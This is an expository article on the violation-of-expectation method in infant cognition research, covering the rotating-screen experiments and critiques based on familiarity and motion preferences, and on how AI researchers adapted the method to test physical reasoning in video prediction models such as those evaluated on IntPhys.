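# Lessons from infant cognition debates for evaluating physical reasoning in AI

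## How looking time became evidence of knowledge, and how AI researchers took over the method

Violation of expectation is a method for testing what a subject without language expects of the physical world. The experimenter shows an event that breaks a physical rule, such as a ball passing through a wall, and a matched event that obeys it, then compares the subject's responses. With infants, the usual measure is looking time, which is how long the child watches a display before turning away. Since 1985, developmental psychologists have used the method to argue that babies a few months old have an intuitive physics, meaning everyday expectations that objects persist, are solid and fall when nothing supports them. Other psychologists have argued for nearly as long that looking time cannot support that conclusion.

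Since 2018 AI researchers have run the same kind of test on computer models that process video. If a model that predicts what comes next makes larger errors on impossible events than on matched possible ones, researchers take this as a sign that it has learned some physics. They also borrowed the displays shown to infants, and the old debate about what else could produce the result applies to the models too.

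### From searching to looking

Jean Piaget, whose stage theory dominated the study of early development for much of the twentieth century, observed that infants under about eight or nine months do not search for an object they have just watched someone hide. He inferred that they lack object permanence, the expectation that objects continue to exist when out of sight. But searching also requires reaching out and pulling away a cloth, so infants might know the object is still there and lack the motor skill to retrieve it. T. G. R. Bower raised this objection in the 1970s and argued for tests that require no searching.

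Bower's own tests did not last. In many of them an object moved along a track whose middle lay behind a large screen, and Bower recorded whether infants looked ahead to the place where it would come out. He concluded that infants have object permanence by five months. Margoni, Surian and Baillargeon (2024), in *The Violation-of-Expectation Paradigm*, report that other researchers then found confounds in the experiments, explained the results in Piaget's terms or failed to reproduce them. (Renée Baillargeon helped to found the method whose history the three authors tell, and they state that their review is not neutral between theories.)

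In 1985 Baillargeon, Elizabeth Spelke and Stanley Wasserman used habituation, a procedure that infant researchers already trusted. The experimenter repeats one display until the infant's looking falls to a set level, then alternates it with a new display. If the infant looks longer at the new one, the infant can tell the two apart. Baillargeon and her co-workers reasoned that infants might also look longer at an impossible event than at a possible one, and tested this with a screen that seemed to rotate through a solid box. Bower and his critics had already used impossible events in infant research, but measuring the response by looking time was new.

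The change from "familiar versus novel" to "possible versus impossible" also changed the purpose of the repeated trials. In a habituation study, they make one display familiar, and without them the infant has no reason to prefer either. Violation-of-expectation studies use them only to help the infant take in the scene, and some experimenters leave them out. Amy Needham and Baillargeon did so in 1993, when they showed 4.5-month-olds a gloved hand letting go of a box, either on a platform or in mid-air beside it. The box stayed where it was in both cases, and the infants looked longer when it was in mid-air.

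### What a longer look can show

Several inferences separate that result from the claim that 4.5-month-olds expect unsupported things to fall, and each of them can fail.

Longer looking at one display shows that infants can tell it from the other, but by itself it shows nothing more. Wilson, Bethell and Nawroth (2023) make this point about both infants and animals in *The use of gaze to study cognition*. They find it paradoxical that researchers interpret the same long look as surprise in one experimental design and as preference, interest, a response to novelty or even anxiety in others. The interpretation depends on the design, so researchers have to show that their design justifies it.

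To conclude that the broken rule caused the difference in looking time, the experimenter must rule out every other difference between the displays. A box in mid-air, for example, may be more eye-catching than a box on a platform. That would be a low-level confound, a perceptual difference that could produce the result without any knowledge of support. Needham and Baillargeon therefore ran a control in which the hand put the box in the same two places and kept hold of it. The infants looked about equally at both, so the box's position alone cannot explain the first result.

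The next step is to infer an expectation from surprise, but it is unclear when the infant forms that expectation. An infant may predict that the box will drop, or may make no prediction and find the outcome odd only after seeing it. Margoni and colleagues argue that infants interpret events as they unfold, citing pupil and brain responses very soon after a violation and cases in which infants look ahead to the right outcome. They still allow that infants often form the expectation only after seeing the outcome. A model trained to predict future frames can only form its expectation beforehand, so the analogy between infant and machine is already slightly inexact.

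The last step is from an expectation to knowledge of a general principle. Infants' expectations can be wrong. At 7.5 months, they look longer when a box balances on a narrow support under its middle third, even though this is physically possible. Their expectations can also be limited to certain types of event. By 3.5 months, infants respond when a tall object disappears completely behind a short screen, but they don't notice the same mismatch in height until about 7.5 months with containers, 12 months with covers and 14 months with tubes. Margoni and colleagues attribute these delays to what infants include in their mental picture of each type of event, and hold that infants know the underlying principle throughout. A sceptic could argue just as reasonably that infants learn a set of separate rules.

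### Familiarity, novelty and the shape of boredom

The oldest rival explanation doesn't assume that infants understand any physics. Infants sometimes look longer at what is new to them (a novelty preference) and sometimes at what they have already seen (a familiarity preference). Michael Hunter and Elinor Ames proposed in 1988 that a single curve explains both preferences. Interest in a display rises with exposure while the infant is still taking it in, and then falls. An infant tested early therefore prefers the familiar display, while one tested late prefers the new one. Infants move along the curve more slowly when they are younger or the display is more complex.

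The standard illustration is *Familiarity and novelty preferences in infant recognition memory* (Rose, Gottfried and colleagues, 1982), in which infants looked at an object for a set total time and then saw it paired with an object of another shape. At 3.5 months, infants preferred the familiar object after 10 seconds of looking and the new one after 30. At 6.5 months, the same preferences appeared after only 5 and 15 seconds. *Effects of attention on infants' preference for briefly exposed visual stimuli* (1997) found the same order in infants aged three to six months, who preferred the familiar stimulus after 2.5 or 5 seconds of exposure and the new one after 10 or 20.

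Why should interest rise at all? A display has less to teach with every repetition, so one would expect looking to decline from the start. Karni, Mattar and colleagues (2025), in *A Rational Information Gathering Account of Infant Habituation*, offer an answer in which the value of looking at a stimulus s is a product:

V(s) = gain(s) × need(s)

Gain is what the infant would learn from another look, and need is how often the infant can expect to meet the stimulus again. With repetition, gain shrinks and need grows. Their example is a die with unknown odds. An observer who starts by treating all six faces as equally likely and then sees the same face three times in a row should raise the estimated probability of that face from 1/6 to (3 + 1)/(3 + 6), or 4/9. The growth in need outweighs the loss of gain at first but not later, so the product of the two rises and then falls, as Hunter and Ames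 supposed. This result is theoretical and includes no new infant data. Karni and colleagues note that nobody had tested the whole pattern in one study, and that some experiments find no familiarity preference where the account predicts one. *ManyBabies 5* describes a large study designed to test the predicted effects of age, familiarity and complexity together.

In violation-of-expectation experiments, familiarity with the habituation display can explain why an infant looks longer at the impossible event. An infant who has not finished with that display will look longer at the impossible event if it resembles the display, and an infant who has finished will look longer at it if it is the less familiar event. The account has no independent measure of where on the curve a given infant stands, so critics and defenders can both choose the convenient side of the peak after seeing the data. Experiments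 with test trials only, such as the one with the box, avoid the problem because they don't familiarize the infant with anything beforehand.

### Rich and lean interpretations

Psychologists call an explanation of infant behaviour rich if it appeals to abstract knowledge, and lean if it appeals only to simpler processes. They have offered both kinds for an experiment that Baillargeon and Marcia Graber published in 1987. Infants of 5.5 months watched a tall toy rabbit and a short one pass behind a large screen. The experimenters then added a window to the upper half of the screen. Neither rabbit appeared in the window, which is possible for the short rabbit but impossible for the tall one, and the infants looked longer when the tall rabbit passed. On the rich interpretation, they looked longer because they expected its head to show. Richard Bogartz and colleagues proposed a lean interpretation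 in 1997, in which infants follow the rabbit's face and take in only the strip of screen at that height. The window removes part of the strip at the tall rabbit's height but leaves the short rabbit's strip unchanged, and infants look longer at the changed strip.

In one control, some infants first saw two tall rabbits standing on either side of the screen, which hinted at how the trick might work. These infants then looked about equally at the two events. The lean account doesn't explain why the difference in looking time disappeared, because the strip at the tall rabbit's height still had its gap. Margoni and colleagues add that the account is implausible because infants would have to overlook a window about seven times the size of the rabbit's face whenever the short rabbit is on stage.

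Critics such as Marshall Haith object more generally that for every lean explanation an experimenter excludes, dozens remain. Margoni and colleagues answer that only a few of them are credible, given what else psychologists know about how infants see. This reply is fair for infants but much weaker for artificial networks, because nobody has comparable background knowledge about which shortcuts are credible in a network. No engineer would be surprised, for example, if a network attended to a thin strip of the image.

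The distinction between competence and performance protects against the opposite error, which is to conclude from a failed test that an ability is missing. Competence is having an ability, and performance is showing it under the demands of a particular task. Bower's objection to Piaget relied on this distinction, and the explanation that eventually prevailed is a refined version of his. A young infant can keep a hidden object in mind, and can carry out a two-step action to get a visible one, but cannot manage both together. Task demands can also cause failures in looking tests. Six-month-olds failed a test with animated figures that nine-month-olds passed, then succeeded when the animation gave richer cues to depth. Margoni and colleagues list many other possible causes of failure, including events that move too fast, too many trials, tiredness and an earlier visit to the laboratory. Such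 a long list could be used to explain away almost any negative result, so an explanation of this kind should count only once somebody has tested it, as happened with the depth cues.

### Prediction error in place of looking time

AI researchers had their own reasons to want such a test. Many video models learn by predicting future frames, and the obvious way to grade them is by their prediction error. Riochet, Ynocente Castro and colleagues (2018) explain in *IntPhys 2019* why this error is a poor measure of physical understanding. It depends on image resolution, and a model that puts every object in the right place may still score badly because it gets the colours or textures wrong. They proposed using the error indirectly, to force a choice between a possible and an impossible event.

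The surprise score is the distance between the future frames a model predicts and the frames that actually follow, combined over the video. Write it E. Some models measure the distance in pixels and others in a more abstract description of the scene, as Meta's V-JEPA does. For a matched pair, two videos identical except for the event that breaks the rule, the pair score is

S = E(impossible) − E(possible)

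A positive S counts as a correct answer. If a model's errors are unrelated to the violation, S will be positive for about half the pairs, so chance is 50%. The subtraction serves the same purpose as the matched display in an infant study, because it cancels out whatever makes both videos hard to predict.

Luis Piloto and colleagues made the link to infant research explicit in *Probing Physics Knowledge Using Tools from Developmental Psychology* (2018). Their model kept a probability distribution over the hidden state of the scene and revised it with each frame. They defined surprise as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distributions before and after the frame, a standard measure of how much an observation changes an estimate. They chose it because earlier work had linked it to how long people look. They built test videos for five concepts: objects persist, keep their features, move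 on continuous paths, do not pass through one another, and stay inside a container that moves. In one pair of videos, a plank falls onto a cube and either comes to rest on it or ends up flat on the floor, as though the cube had vanished.

Their precautions matter as much as the result. The violation always happened out of sight, so no single frame revealed it. They also added control videos to the training data, with endings that matched those of the impossible tests, such as a plank falling flat in an empty scene. Even with fixed weights, a trained model has a counterpart to the novelty preference, because its error tends to rise on anything unlike its training videos, whether or not it breaks a law of physics. The controls were meant to rule out novelty as the explanation.

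Models trained on one concept at a time showed more surprise on average at the impossible videos for all five concepts. A single model trained on all five together did so for every concept except containment. Piloto and colleagues tested the mean difference over 8,000 pairs of videos, enough for even a very small difference to be statistically significant. When they added an unfamiliar third pillar to the scenes about continuous paths, the separately trained model passed with a t-value of 5.11. That corresponds to a mean difference of about 0.06 standard deviations. If the differences followed a bell curve, the model would show more surprise at the impossible video in only about 52% of pairs. For objects that changed position behind a screen, with more objects present than in training, the t-value was 136, which on the same assumption means about 94% of pairs, so only this second result looks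 like a reliable expectation.

Surprise scores are now one of three common ways to test a model's physics. *PhiZero* (2026), for example, reports the percentage of matched pairs in which its model assigns the possible video a higher likelihood than the impossible one. A second way is to question multimodal language models, which take in images or video along with text and reply in text. The MVP benchmark, which *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026) adapts, uses the same question for two nearly identical videos that require opposite answers, so a model that always gives the same answer gets one of them wrong. The third way, used in *Physics-IQ Verified* (2026), is to have a model generate video and check whether the events in it obey physics. The three methods require different abilities. A wrong answer may come from trouble with language, and an implausible video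 from trouble with drawing, so a failure on either test again raises the question of competence and performance.

### The four videos of IntPhys

The IntPhys benchmark, by Riochet and colleagues, has been a model for much of the later work. The review *Benchmarks for Physical Reasoning AI* (2023) lists it as the earliest of the physical-reasoning benchmarks it covers. The 15,000 training videos in IntPhys all show physically possible events because, according to the review, a model trained on labelled impossible videos could learn to recognize them by statistical cues unrelated to physics.

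The test videos come in sets of four. In a set on object permanence, each video opens with either one object or two, a screen rises until it hides them, and the screen then drops to reveal either one object or two. The four videos cover every combination of beginning and ending. A model could ignore the beginning and simply find scenes with two objects harder to predict, with an error of, say, 5 for those and 3 for scenes with one.

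| Objects before → after | Event | Error of a model that judges the ending alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 → 1 | possible | 3 |
| 2 → 2 | possible | 5 |
| 1 → 2 | impossible | 5 |
| 2 → 1 | impossible | 3 |

When the videos that begin alike are paired, S is 5 − 3 = 2 for those that open with one object, which is correct, and 3 − 5 = −2 for those that open with two, which is wrong. The model scores 50%, as would any model that judged only the beginning. The two possible videos together also contain exactly the same pixels as the two impossible ones. Only their order in time differs, so a preference for a colour, a shape or a number of objects cannot help.

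A model could still pass by comparing only the first and last frames. Riochet and colleagues anticipated this and added videos with two violations that cancel out, in which an object is absent, then present, then absent again, so the first and last frames are consistent. They suspected that their human raters also compared only the beginning and end when the changes were hidden. The evidence for this is thin, because the raters' error rate was at most one percentage point higher for hidden scenes with two violations than for those with one.

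Half the violations happen in plain view and half behind a screen, and this difference mattered most. On object permanence, the better of the two baseline networks chose wrongly in 7% of sets when the change was visible and in 52% when it was hidden, which is no better than chance. A network that had learned only that the next moment usually resembles the last would produce much the same pattern. The human raters erred on 18% of visible and 30% of hidden changes, but their results are not directly comparable with the network's because they judged each clip without its matched partner. When Riochet and colleagues ranked the network's scores across all the videos at once, its error on visible changes rose to 37%. Two years later, *Occlusion resistant learning of intuitive physics from videos* (2020) reported clear gains on hidden events with a model that tracks objects through long occlusions,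 though it still struggled with broken trajectories behind a screen.

The scoring rule also affects how good a model's result looks. Riochet and colleagues counted a set as correct if the model rated the two possible videos, taken together, as more plausible than the two impossible ones. For the successor benchmark, IntPhys 2, *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* requires the model to rate each possible video as more plausible than each impossible one. Random scores would meet the first rule half the time and the second one time in six, so a result of 40% is below chance under the first rule and well above it under the second.

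Passing the IntPhys tests doesn't show how widely a model's expectations apply. Every object and texture in the tests also appears in the training videos, and all the scenes come from one game engine, so a model could pass with rules that hold nowhere else, much as an infant's rule about screens does not yet cover tubes. Passing also doesn't show whether a model can use what it has learned. Riochet and colleagues compare their benchmark to unit testing in software, where an engineer checks one component at a time, and note that a system with superb physical understanding by this measure might still fail completely at connecting it with language.

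## The rotating-screen experiments and the familiarity objection

An IntPhys test set contains every combination of beginning and ending, so a preference for one kind of picture cannot determine the score. The 1985 infant experiment that started the violation-of-expectation method was not balanced this way. Every infant first watched the same display many times, and that display looked more like the impossible event than the possible one. Critics argue that this resemblance, or the greater movement in the impossible event, explains the result without assuming that infants know anything about hidden objects.

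### The screen and the box

Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman (1985), in *Object permanence in five-month-old infants*, tested 21 infants averaging five months and twelve days old. Each infant sat on a parent's lap, facing a wooden screen hinged to the floor of a small stage. The screen started flat, pointing towards the infant, and rotated like a drawbridge through 180 degrees until it lay flat on the far side, then back again. Habituation ended when the infant's looking time over three consecutive trials had fallen to half its initial level or less, which took about seven trials.

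The experimenters then placed a yellow box behind the screen and alternated two events, showing each up to three times. In the possible event, the screen rose, hid the box, stopped against it at 120 degrees and returned. In the impossible event, the screen swung through the full 180 degrees as though the box were not there, and when it returned, the box stood where it had been. The illusion depended on a one-way mirror and a second stage without a box. The habituation display used the same switch between stages, so that any flicker in the lighting would already be familiar.

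The full rotation is odd only to someone who expects both that the box is still there and that solid objects do not pass through one another. Baillargeon and colleagues reasoned that infants without these expectations would attend only to the screen and look longer at the possible event, because its short rotation was new. Instead, the infants looked longer at the impossible event (p = 0.0004). A control group of 22 infants saw the same rotations with the box out of the screen's path and showed no overall preference (p = 0.42), although those who saw the full rotation first did look longer at it in the first pair of trials.

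Baillargeon (1987), in *Object Permanence in 3 1/2- and 4 1/2-Month-Old Infants*, extended the test to younger infants. This time the control had no box at all, since infants might stare at a box to the side and ignore the screen. The short rotation was now 112 degrees. Twelve infants aged about four and a half months looked for an average of 29.2 seconds at the impossible event and 17.7 at the possible one. Twelve others saw the same rotations without a box, and looked for 15.1 seconds at the full rotation and 16.2 at the short one. The difference that the box made can be written as

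box effect = (29.2 − 17.7) − (15.1 − 16.2) = 12.6 seconds

A simple preference for full rotations would add the same amount to both brackets and cancel out. Similarly, whatever makes both videos in a pair hard to predict cancels out of a video model's pair score.

At three and a half months, 40 infants, half of them in a control without the box, showed no reliable preference overall. Baillargeon then noticed that those who had habituated quickly, in six or seven trials, behaved differently from the rest. With the box present, the nine fast habituators looked for 23.8 seconds at the impossible event and 14.7 at the possible one. The eleven slow habituators looked for 23.5 and 27.7 seconds, which is not a reliable difference. A split discovered in the data is weak evidence by itself, so Baillargeon repeated the test with 24 more infants and a Mr. Potato Head toy in place of the box. The pattern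 was the same, with fast habituators looking for 22.0 seconds at the impossible event and 14.2 at the possible one, and slow habituators for 23.2 and 26.4.

### Familiarity and motion as rival causes

The experimenters made the full rotation familiar to guard against a novelty preference, but this left the result open to a familiarity preference. An infant who had not finished taking in the full rotation would keep looking at it, whether or not a box stood in the way. The impossible event also has more movement, and infants may prefer to watch things that move more. In the 1987 version, the screen covered an average of 36 degrees a second in the impossible event and 25 in the possible one.

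Rivera, Wakeley and Langer (1999) tested the preference for motion by leaving out habituation. According to Allen and Bickhard (2013), infants looked longer at a 180-degree rotation than at a 112-degree one whether or not they saw a box, and both groups looked at the full rotation for about as long. Rivera and colleagues could therefore explain why Baillargeon's control group had looked equally at the two rotations. They proposed that those infants liked the full rotation for its motion and the short one for its novelty, and that the two preferences cancelled out.

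This explains the control group well enough, but the box group is harder to explain. Those infants had watched the same rotation beforehand and saw the same two rotations at test, so their two preferences should also have cancelled out. A critic still has to explain why the box would make one preference outweigh the other.

In her reply to critics, Baillargeon often pointed to differences in procedure, such as a dark room instead of a bright one, a viewing distance of 100 centimetres instead of 65, and ten seconds between trials instead of two or three. Allen and Bickhard doubt that such details would matter to an infant who really has the concepts in question. They might matter, since six-month-olds failed the animated task but succeeded in a version with better depth cues. But pointing out a difference in procedure does not show that it caused the result, so each such explanation needs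 its own test.

### Which comparisons separate the explanations

Researchers can separate the three explanations only by varying both what infants see before the test and whether the box is present. The table shows which rotation infants should look at longer if each explanation alone were correct.

| Rotation repeated before the test | Box in the path at test? | Object knowledge | Familiarity preference | Motion preference |
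|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Yes | Full | Full | Full |
| Full | No | Equal | Full | Full |
| Short | Yes | Full | Short | Full |
| Short | No | Equal | Short | Full |
| None | Yes | Full | Equal | Full |
| None | No | Equal | Equal | Full |

The top row shows the original result, which all three explanations predict. When the full rotation is repeated before the test and the box is absent at test, only object knowledge predicts equal looking at the two rotations, as Baillargeon found. When nothing is repeated and there is no box, only a motion preference predicts longer looking at the full rotation, as Rivera and colleagues found. Repeating the short rotation is the clearest test of familiarity, because only familiarity then predicts longer looking at the short rotation.

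Bogartz, Shinskey and Schilling (2000), in *Object Permanence in Five-and-a-Half-Month-Old Infants?*, built an experiment around this kind of crossing. They expressed looking time as a sum:

looking time = L ± R ± B ± P

L is the infant's general level of looking. R is added if the rotation differs from habituation and subtracted if it is the same, so a negative R means a familiarity preference. B follows the same rule for the presence or absence of the box. P is added for the impossible event and subtracted for possible ones. After habituation to the full rotation without a box, the equation gives L − R + B + P for the impossible event and L + R + B − P for the possible event with the box, a difference of 2P − 2R. Infants would therefore look longer at the impossible event if impossibility mattered (a positive P) or if they preferred the familiar rotation (a negative R), and the two original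 test events cannot distinguish these cases.

Their first experiment divided 36 infants, aged about five and a half months, into three groups. Each group habituated to a different event, and every infant then saw all four test events once. The mean looking times, in seconds, were as follows.

| Habituation event | Full, no box | Short, box | Full, box (impossible) | Short, no box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
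| Full, no box | 11.0 | 18.7 | 13.9 | 14.2 |
| Short, box | 20.4 | 10.4 | 18.9 | 16.4 |
| Full, box (impossible) | 13.3 | 17.6 | 12.1 | 20.1 |

In all three groups, infants looked least at the event they had habituated to and longest at the one that changed both the rotation and the box. Across the groups, they looked at the impossible event for an average of 14.9 seconds, compared with 15.8 seconds for the other events. Adding P to the equation did not significantly improve its fit (p = 0.92). Infants habituated to the impossible event also watched it for only 170 seconds in total during habituation, while the other two groups watched their possible events for about 244 seconds.

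Looking times were also nearly the same whichever event came first. Infants who switched from the short rotation with the box to the impossible event looked for 18.9 seconds, and those who switched the other way looked for 17.6. Bogartz and colleagues take this as a sign that infants compare what they see with what they remember, since a violation should affect looking times in only one direction.

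These data conflict with Baillargeon's on the decisive measure, the box effect. The box effect equals 2P in the equation, so the 1987 figures imply a P of 6.3 seconds and almost no preference for either rotation. The same calculation on the top row of the table gives a box effect of about −1.6 seconds. The disagreement is therefore about what infants do when the box is in the way, and arguing further about the original numbers will not settle it.

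The null result calls for caution because the top row rests on 12 infants with one look at each event, and those infants always saw a short rotation first at test. In Baillargeon's study of four-and-a-half-month-olds, infants who began with the short rotation showed no preference when both conditions were combined, while those who began with the full rotation looked almost ten seconds longer at the full one. Bogartz and colleagues explain their failure to reproduce the 1985 result by dividing the group into seven infants who preferred the new rotation and five who preferred the familiar one. Those five did look longer at the impossible event, but this was almost guaranteed because their looks at that event were part of the basis for putting them in the familiarity group.

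Their second experiment is more convincing because it controlled familiarity directly. The 52 infants watched either the full or the short rotation, without a box, for three or seven trials. After three trials, they looked longer at whichever rotation they had seen, by 6.9 seconds for the full rotation and 8.5 for the short one, averaged over tests with and without the box. After seven trials, infants who had watched the short rotation looked 7.7 seconds longer at the full one, while those who had watched the full rotation had no reliable preference. The preference for the short rotation after three trials is hard to explain by motion or by knowledge of solid objects. In a separate study by Thomas Schilling, infants familiarized with the short rotation similarly looked longer at the possible event.

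These experiments show that a familiarity preference can produce the 1985 pattern, but it is less certain that it did so in 1985. Infants in the original study watched about seven trials before reaching the habituation criterion, and in the Bogartz experiment the preference for the familiar full rotation had disappeared after seven trials. However, the number of trials is only a rough guide to how much an infant has taken in, and Bogartz and colleagues expect infants to differ even after meeting the same criterion.

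Cashon and Cohen (2000), in *Eight-Month-Old Infants' Perception of Possible and Impossible Events*, tested older infants with computer animations of the screen and allowed up to 20 habituation trials. According to Allen and Bickhard, infants who habituated fully looked longer at the possible event, in which the rotation was new, and infants who never reached the criterion looked longer at the impossible one. A familiarity account predicts this pattern. But infants begin to search for hidden objects by eight or nine months, so even Piaget would have credited many of them with some object permanence. If they still looked longer at the possible event, thorough habituation may have masked what they knew. The result is therefore stronger evidence against the rotating screen as a test than against the claim that infants know about hidden objects.

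### A model that has no objects in it

In *Using Dynamic Field Theory to Rethink Infant Habituation*, Schöner and Thelen (2006) simulated infant looking with a model that has no object knowledge. The model has two linked "fields", populations of simulated neurons tuned to visible properties of a display. Activity in one field drives looking. It also builds up inhibition in the other field until the simulated infant looks away. Repetition strengthens this inhibition, which shortens later looks. The amount that looking recovers at test depends on the depth of habituation, the strength of the new input and how much it differs from the old one. By adjusting these values, Schöner and Thelen reproduced results from several of Baillargeon's screen experiments.

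A system of this kind could respond to the box without treating it as solid. With no box, the full rotation at test is the same display that built up the inhibition, which offsets the attraction of its greater motion. Adding a box makes both test displays differ from the habituation display, so the inhibition is weaker for both and the extra motion can make a difference. This would supply the reason missing from Rivera's explanation. It also suggests that a box beside the path should have much the same effect as a box in the path. The 1985 control gives this idea slight support at best, because infants with the box to the side preferred the full rotation only if they saw it first, and only in the first pair of trials.

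The model's flexibility is also its main weakness. Small changes in procedure can switch it between predicting a familiarity preference and a novelty preference, and experimenters seldom know in advance the values that would determine its prediction. Reproducing a result after the fact shows that the result does not require object knowledge, but does not show whether infants work that way. Perone and Spencer (2013) object that such models treat looking only as an output of mental processing and leave out that infants also look around to explore.

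### The evidence for object knowledge

Defenders of the original interpretation can point to the controls. The full rotation is equally familiar and involves the same motion whether the box is present or absent, yet Baillargeon's four-and-a-half-month-olds preferred it only when the box was in the way. Critics have to explain that result as well as produce their own.

The fast habituators' results are also hard to explain on a familiarity account. If infants look longer at the impossible event because of unfinished processing, the effect should be strongest in those who are slow to habituate. But in both groups of three-and-a-half-month-olds, the fast habituators looked longer at the impossible event, while the slow ones had no reliable preference. The fast habituators also looked at the possible event for about as long (14.7 seconds) as they had looked in their last three habituation trials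 (14.1 seconds), although the rotation had changed. A novelty preference should have made them look longer. However, the slow habituators were fussier during the test, so tiredness may have hidden a preference.

Baillargeon's *Young infants' reasoning about the physical and spatial properties of a hidden object* (1987) tested more than whether infants know the hidden box still exists. Seven-month-olds considered the object's height and whether it could be squashed when judging how far the screen should turn. A preference for one rotation over another does not explain why the stopping point they expected depended on what was behind the screen.

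The familiarity objection does not apply to tests without habituation. Wang, Baillargeon and Brueckner (2004) showed four-month-olds only test trials, and the infants looked longer when a wide object disappeared completely behind a narrow screen or inside a narrow container. This supports the broader claim that young infants keep track of hidden objects, but it does not make the rotating-screen experiments good evidence for that claim. When Rivera and colleagues dropped habituation from the rotating-screen task, infants looked longer at the full rotation even without a box.

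Wang and colleagues also suggested that the familiarity effects in the critics' experiments might come from a different mental system than the one that responds to violations. Allen and Bickhard object that this is circular, because we can tell which system is at work only by first deciding whether the result reflects familiarity or impossibility. Margoni and colleagues make a better argument from an experiment on buried objects. Five-month-olds who had repeatedly seen an object emerge from where it was buried looked longer when it emerged somewhere else. Infants who saw the events in the reverse order did not look longer at the change. A simple comparison with memory should work equally well in both directions, as Bogartz and colleagues found with the screen.

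The tall and short rabbits pose a different problem for the lean account. If infants take in only a strip of the screen level with the rabbit's face, they must miss the window in every trial with the short rabbit, even while the rabbit is out of sight and the screen is the only thing to look at. But the two rabbits appeared in alternate trials, so infants would have to see the window with the tall rabbit and then miss it again with the short one. Margoni and colleagues find this implausible, especially as the screen with the window also had a new colour. In the critics' favour, when Bogartz and his co-workers applied their crossed design to the rabbits, infants who saw the impossible event during habituation did not look at it longer than others looked at the possible one.

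### Can anyone rule out every lean explanation?

Haith's objection that dozens of lean explanations always remain applies to the whole method, and Richard Aslin and József Fiser also raised it in 2005. Margoni and colleagues reply that only a few of these explanations are plausible. Their reply works well against the strip explanation of the rabbits, but much less well against preferences for familiarity and motion, which are plausible and which experimenters have measured in infants of the right age. Experimenters can rule out these preferences as explanations only with a control.

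Haith also suspected that infants watching an impossible event feel only a vague unease at something odd. If so, the same odd event should produce that unease in any setting. But six-month-olds look longer when a box vanishes from behind a screen if they have seen that it is inert, but not if they have seen it move by itself. Aslin and Fiser made a narrower point that Margoni and colleagues accept. Researchers use looking times in seconds to reach a yes-or-no conclusion, so a difference twice as large does not mean that the violation was twice as surprising.

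Counting how often infants look at a parent might help where looking time is ambiguous. Dunn and Bremner (2016), in *Investigating looking and social looking measures as an index of infant violation*, repeatedly showed six-month-olds a hand putting a toy behind a screen, which then dropped to reveal the toy. At test, ten infants saw a new toy go behind the screen and the same new toy appear. Another ten saw the old toy go behind the screen and a different one appear, which is impossible. Looking time rose in both groups and did not differ significantly between them. But infants who saw the impossible switch turned to look at their parent an average of 1.88 times in the first test trial, compared with 1.1 times in the other group. The groups were small and the difference appeared only in that trial. Dunn and Bremner propose using the same measure for the rotating screen, where it could help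 separate a response to the violation from a preference for motion.

Margoni and colleagues describe three kinds of control for looking-time studies and illustrate them with experiments on fairness. Nine-month-olds watched a person divide two items between two moving, talking penguin puppets, and looked longer when one puppet received both items. The infants may have expected a fair division, or the lopsided arrangement may have caught their eye. A no-expectation control keeps the eye-catching feature but removes the reason for the expectation. When the puppets neither moved nor talked, the arrangement was just as lopsided, but infants looked equally long at the two outcomes.

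A shallow-expectation control tests whether infants have a simpler expectation than the one the researcher proposes. The nine-month-olds might have expected similar individuals to have similar numbers of things, however they got them. In this control, the person lifted covers to reveal items already in front of the puppets. The infants again looked as long at equal amounts as at unequal ones, so the act of dividing mattered.

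In a conceptual-variation control, the researcher changes the situation in a way that should change infants' expectation, then checks whether their looking changes too. When a monkey puppet had two items to divide between another monkey and a giraffe, 19-month-olds looked longer at an equal division than at one that gave both items to the other monkey. When there were three items, enough for both monkeys and the giraffe, they looked longer at the unequal divisions. A lean explanation has to predict this reversal, which is much harder than predicting one preference.

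Both original controls for the rotating screen are no-expectation controls. Removing the box keeps the rotations but removes any effect of seeing a box and a rotation together. Moving the box aside keeps both in view but may draw attention away from the screen. Neither control rules out a shallower expectation that Andrew Meltzoff and Keith Moore proposed in 1998. On their account, infants remember that a box stood in a certain place and notice a mismatch when the screen lies flat and the place is empty. This requires no belief that the box continued to exist while hidden. The experiment on height and compressibility is harder to explain this way, because remembering where an object stood does not tell an infant how far a screen can press into it. But those infants were seven months old, and for three-and-a-half-month-olds the screen results still depend on the few who habituated quickly.

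## Infants who notice an impossible event and toddlers who search in the wrong place

The infants in the rotating-screen experiments only had to watch. Two-year-olds who have to search for a rolling ball often look in a place it could have reached only by going through a wall. This is surprising if infants already know that one solid object cannot pass through another, because older children should be able to use that knowledge to work out where the ball stopped. Psychologists therefore have two tests of what looks like one ability, and children seem to pass the watching test well before the searching test.

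### Shelves, windows and doors

Elizabeth Spelke and three co-workers published the best-known infant results in 1992. Four-month-olds repeatedly watched an object fall to the floor of a stage. The experimenters then added a solid shelf above the floor, put a screen in front and dropped the object again. When they removed the screen, infants looked longer if the object lay on the floor, below the shelf, than if it lay on the shelf. In a sideways version, infants of two and a half months responded to the same kind of impossible event. In *Early knowledge of object motion* (1994), Spelke, Katz and colleagues concluded that infants of six and ten months also expect a hidden object to follow a connected and unobstructed path.

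Hood, Carey and Prasada (2000), in *Predicting the Outcomes of Physical Events*, turned the shelf experiment into a hiding game. Thirty children aged two watched a ball drop behind a screen three times, and each time then saw it on the stage floor. The experimenter then added a shelf, with one cup on top and another below. After putting the screen back, the experimenter dropped the ball into the upper cup. Only 12 of the 30 children (40%) reached for the upper cup.

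That result is worse than it looks, because children of this age favour the upper cup. In a group that had to guess, 83% chose it, probably because it was easier to reach. In another group, which had seen the ball land on the shelf from the start, 80% chose it. The children who failed were therefore not assuming that things always fall to the lowest point. Most of them searched where they had seen the ball before. At two and a half years, 14 of 15 children chose correctly, but Hood and his co-workers did not check how many children of that age would choose the upper cup anyway.

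A second experiment replaced the cups with two windows and the ball with a beanbag frog, and left the ends of the shelf in view. When the experimenter added the shelf, 12 of 15 two-year-olds looked for the frog below it, as though it had fallen through. When the experimenter took the shelf away, all 12 children in the other group looked in the upper window, as though the frog were hanging in mid-air. In a third experiment, children had to point to where a rolling toy had stopped. On the first trial with a barrier, 47% of two-year-olds and 75% of two-and-a-half-year-olds pointed to the right place.

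Habit explains many of these errors, but probably not all. In a fourth experiment, 20 two-year-olds had no earlier landing place to return to, and they still chose correctly only 45% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. However, they had just played a game in which they could only guess, and some may have kept guessing.

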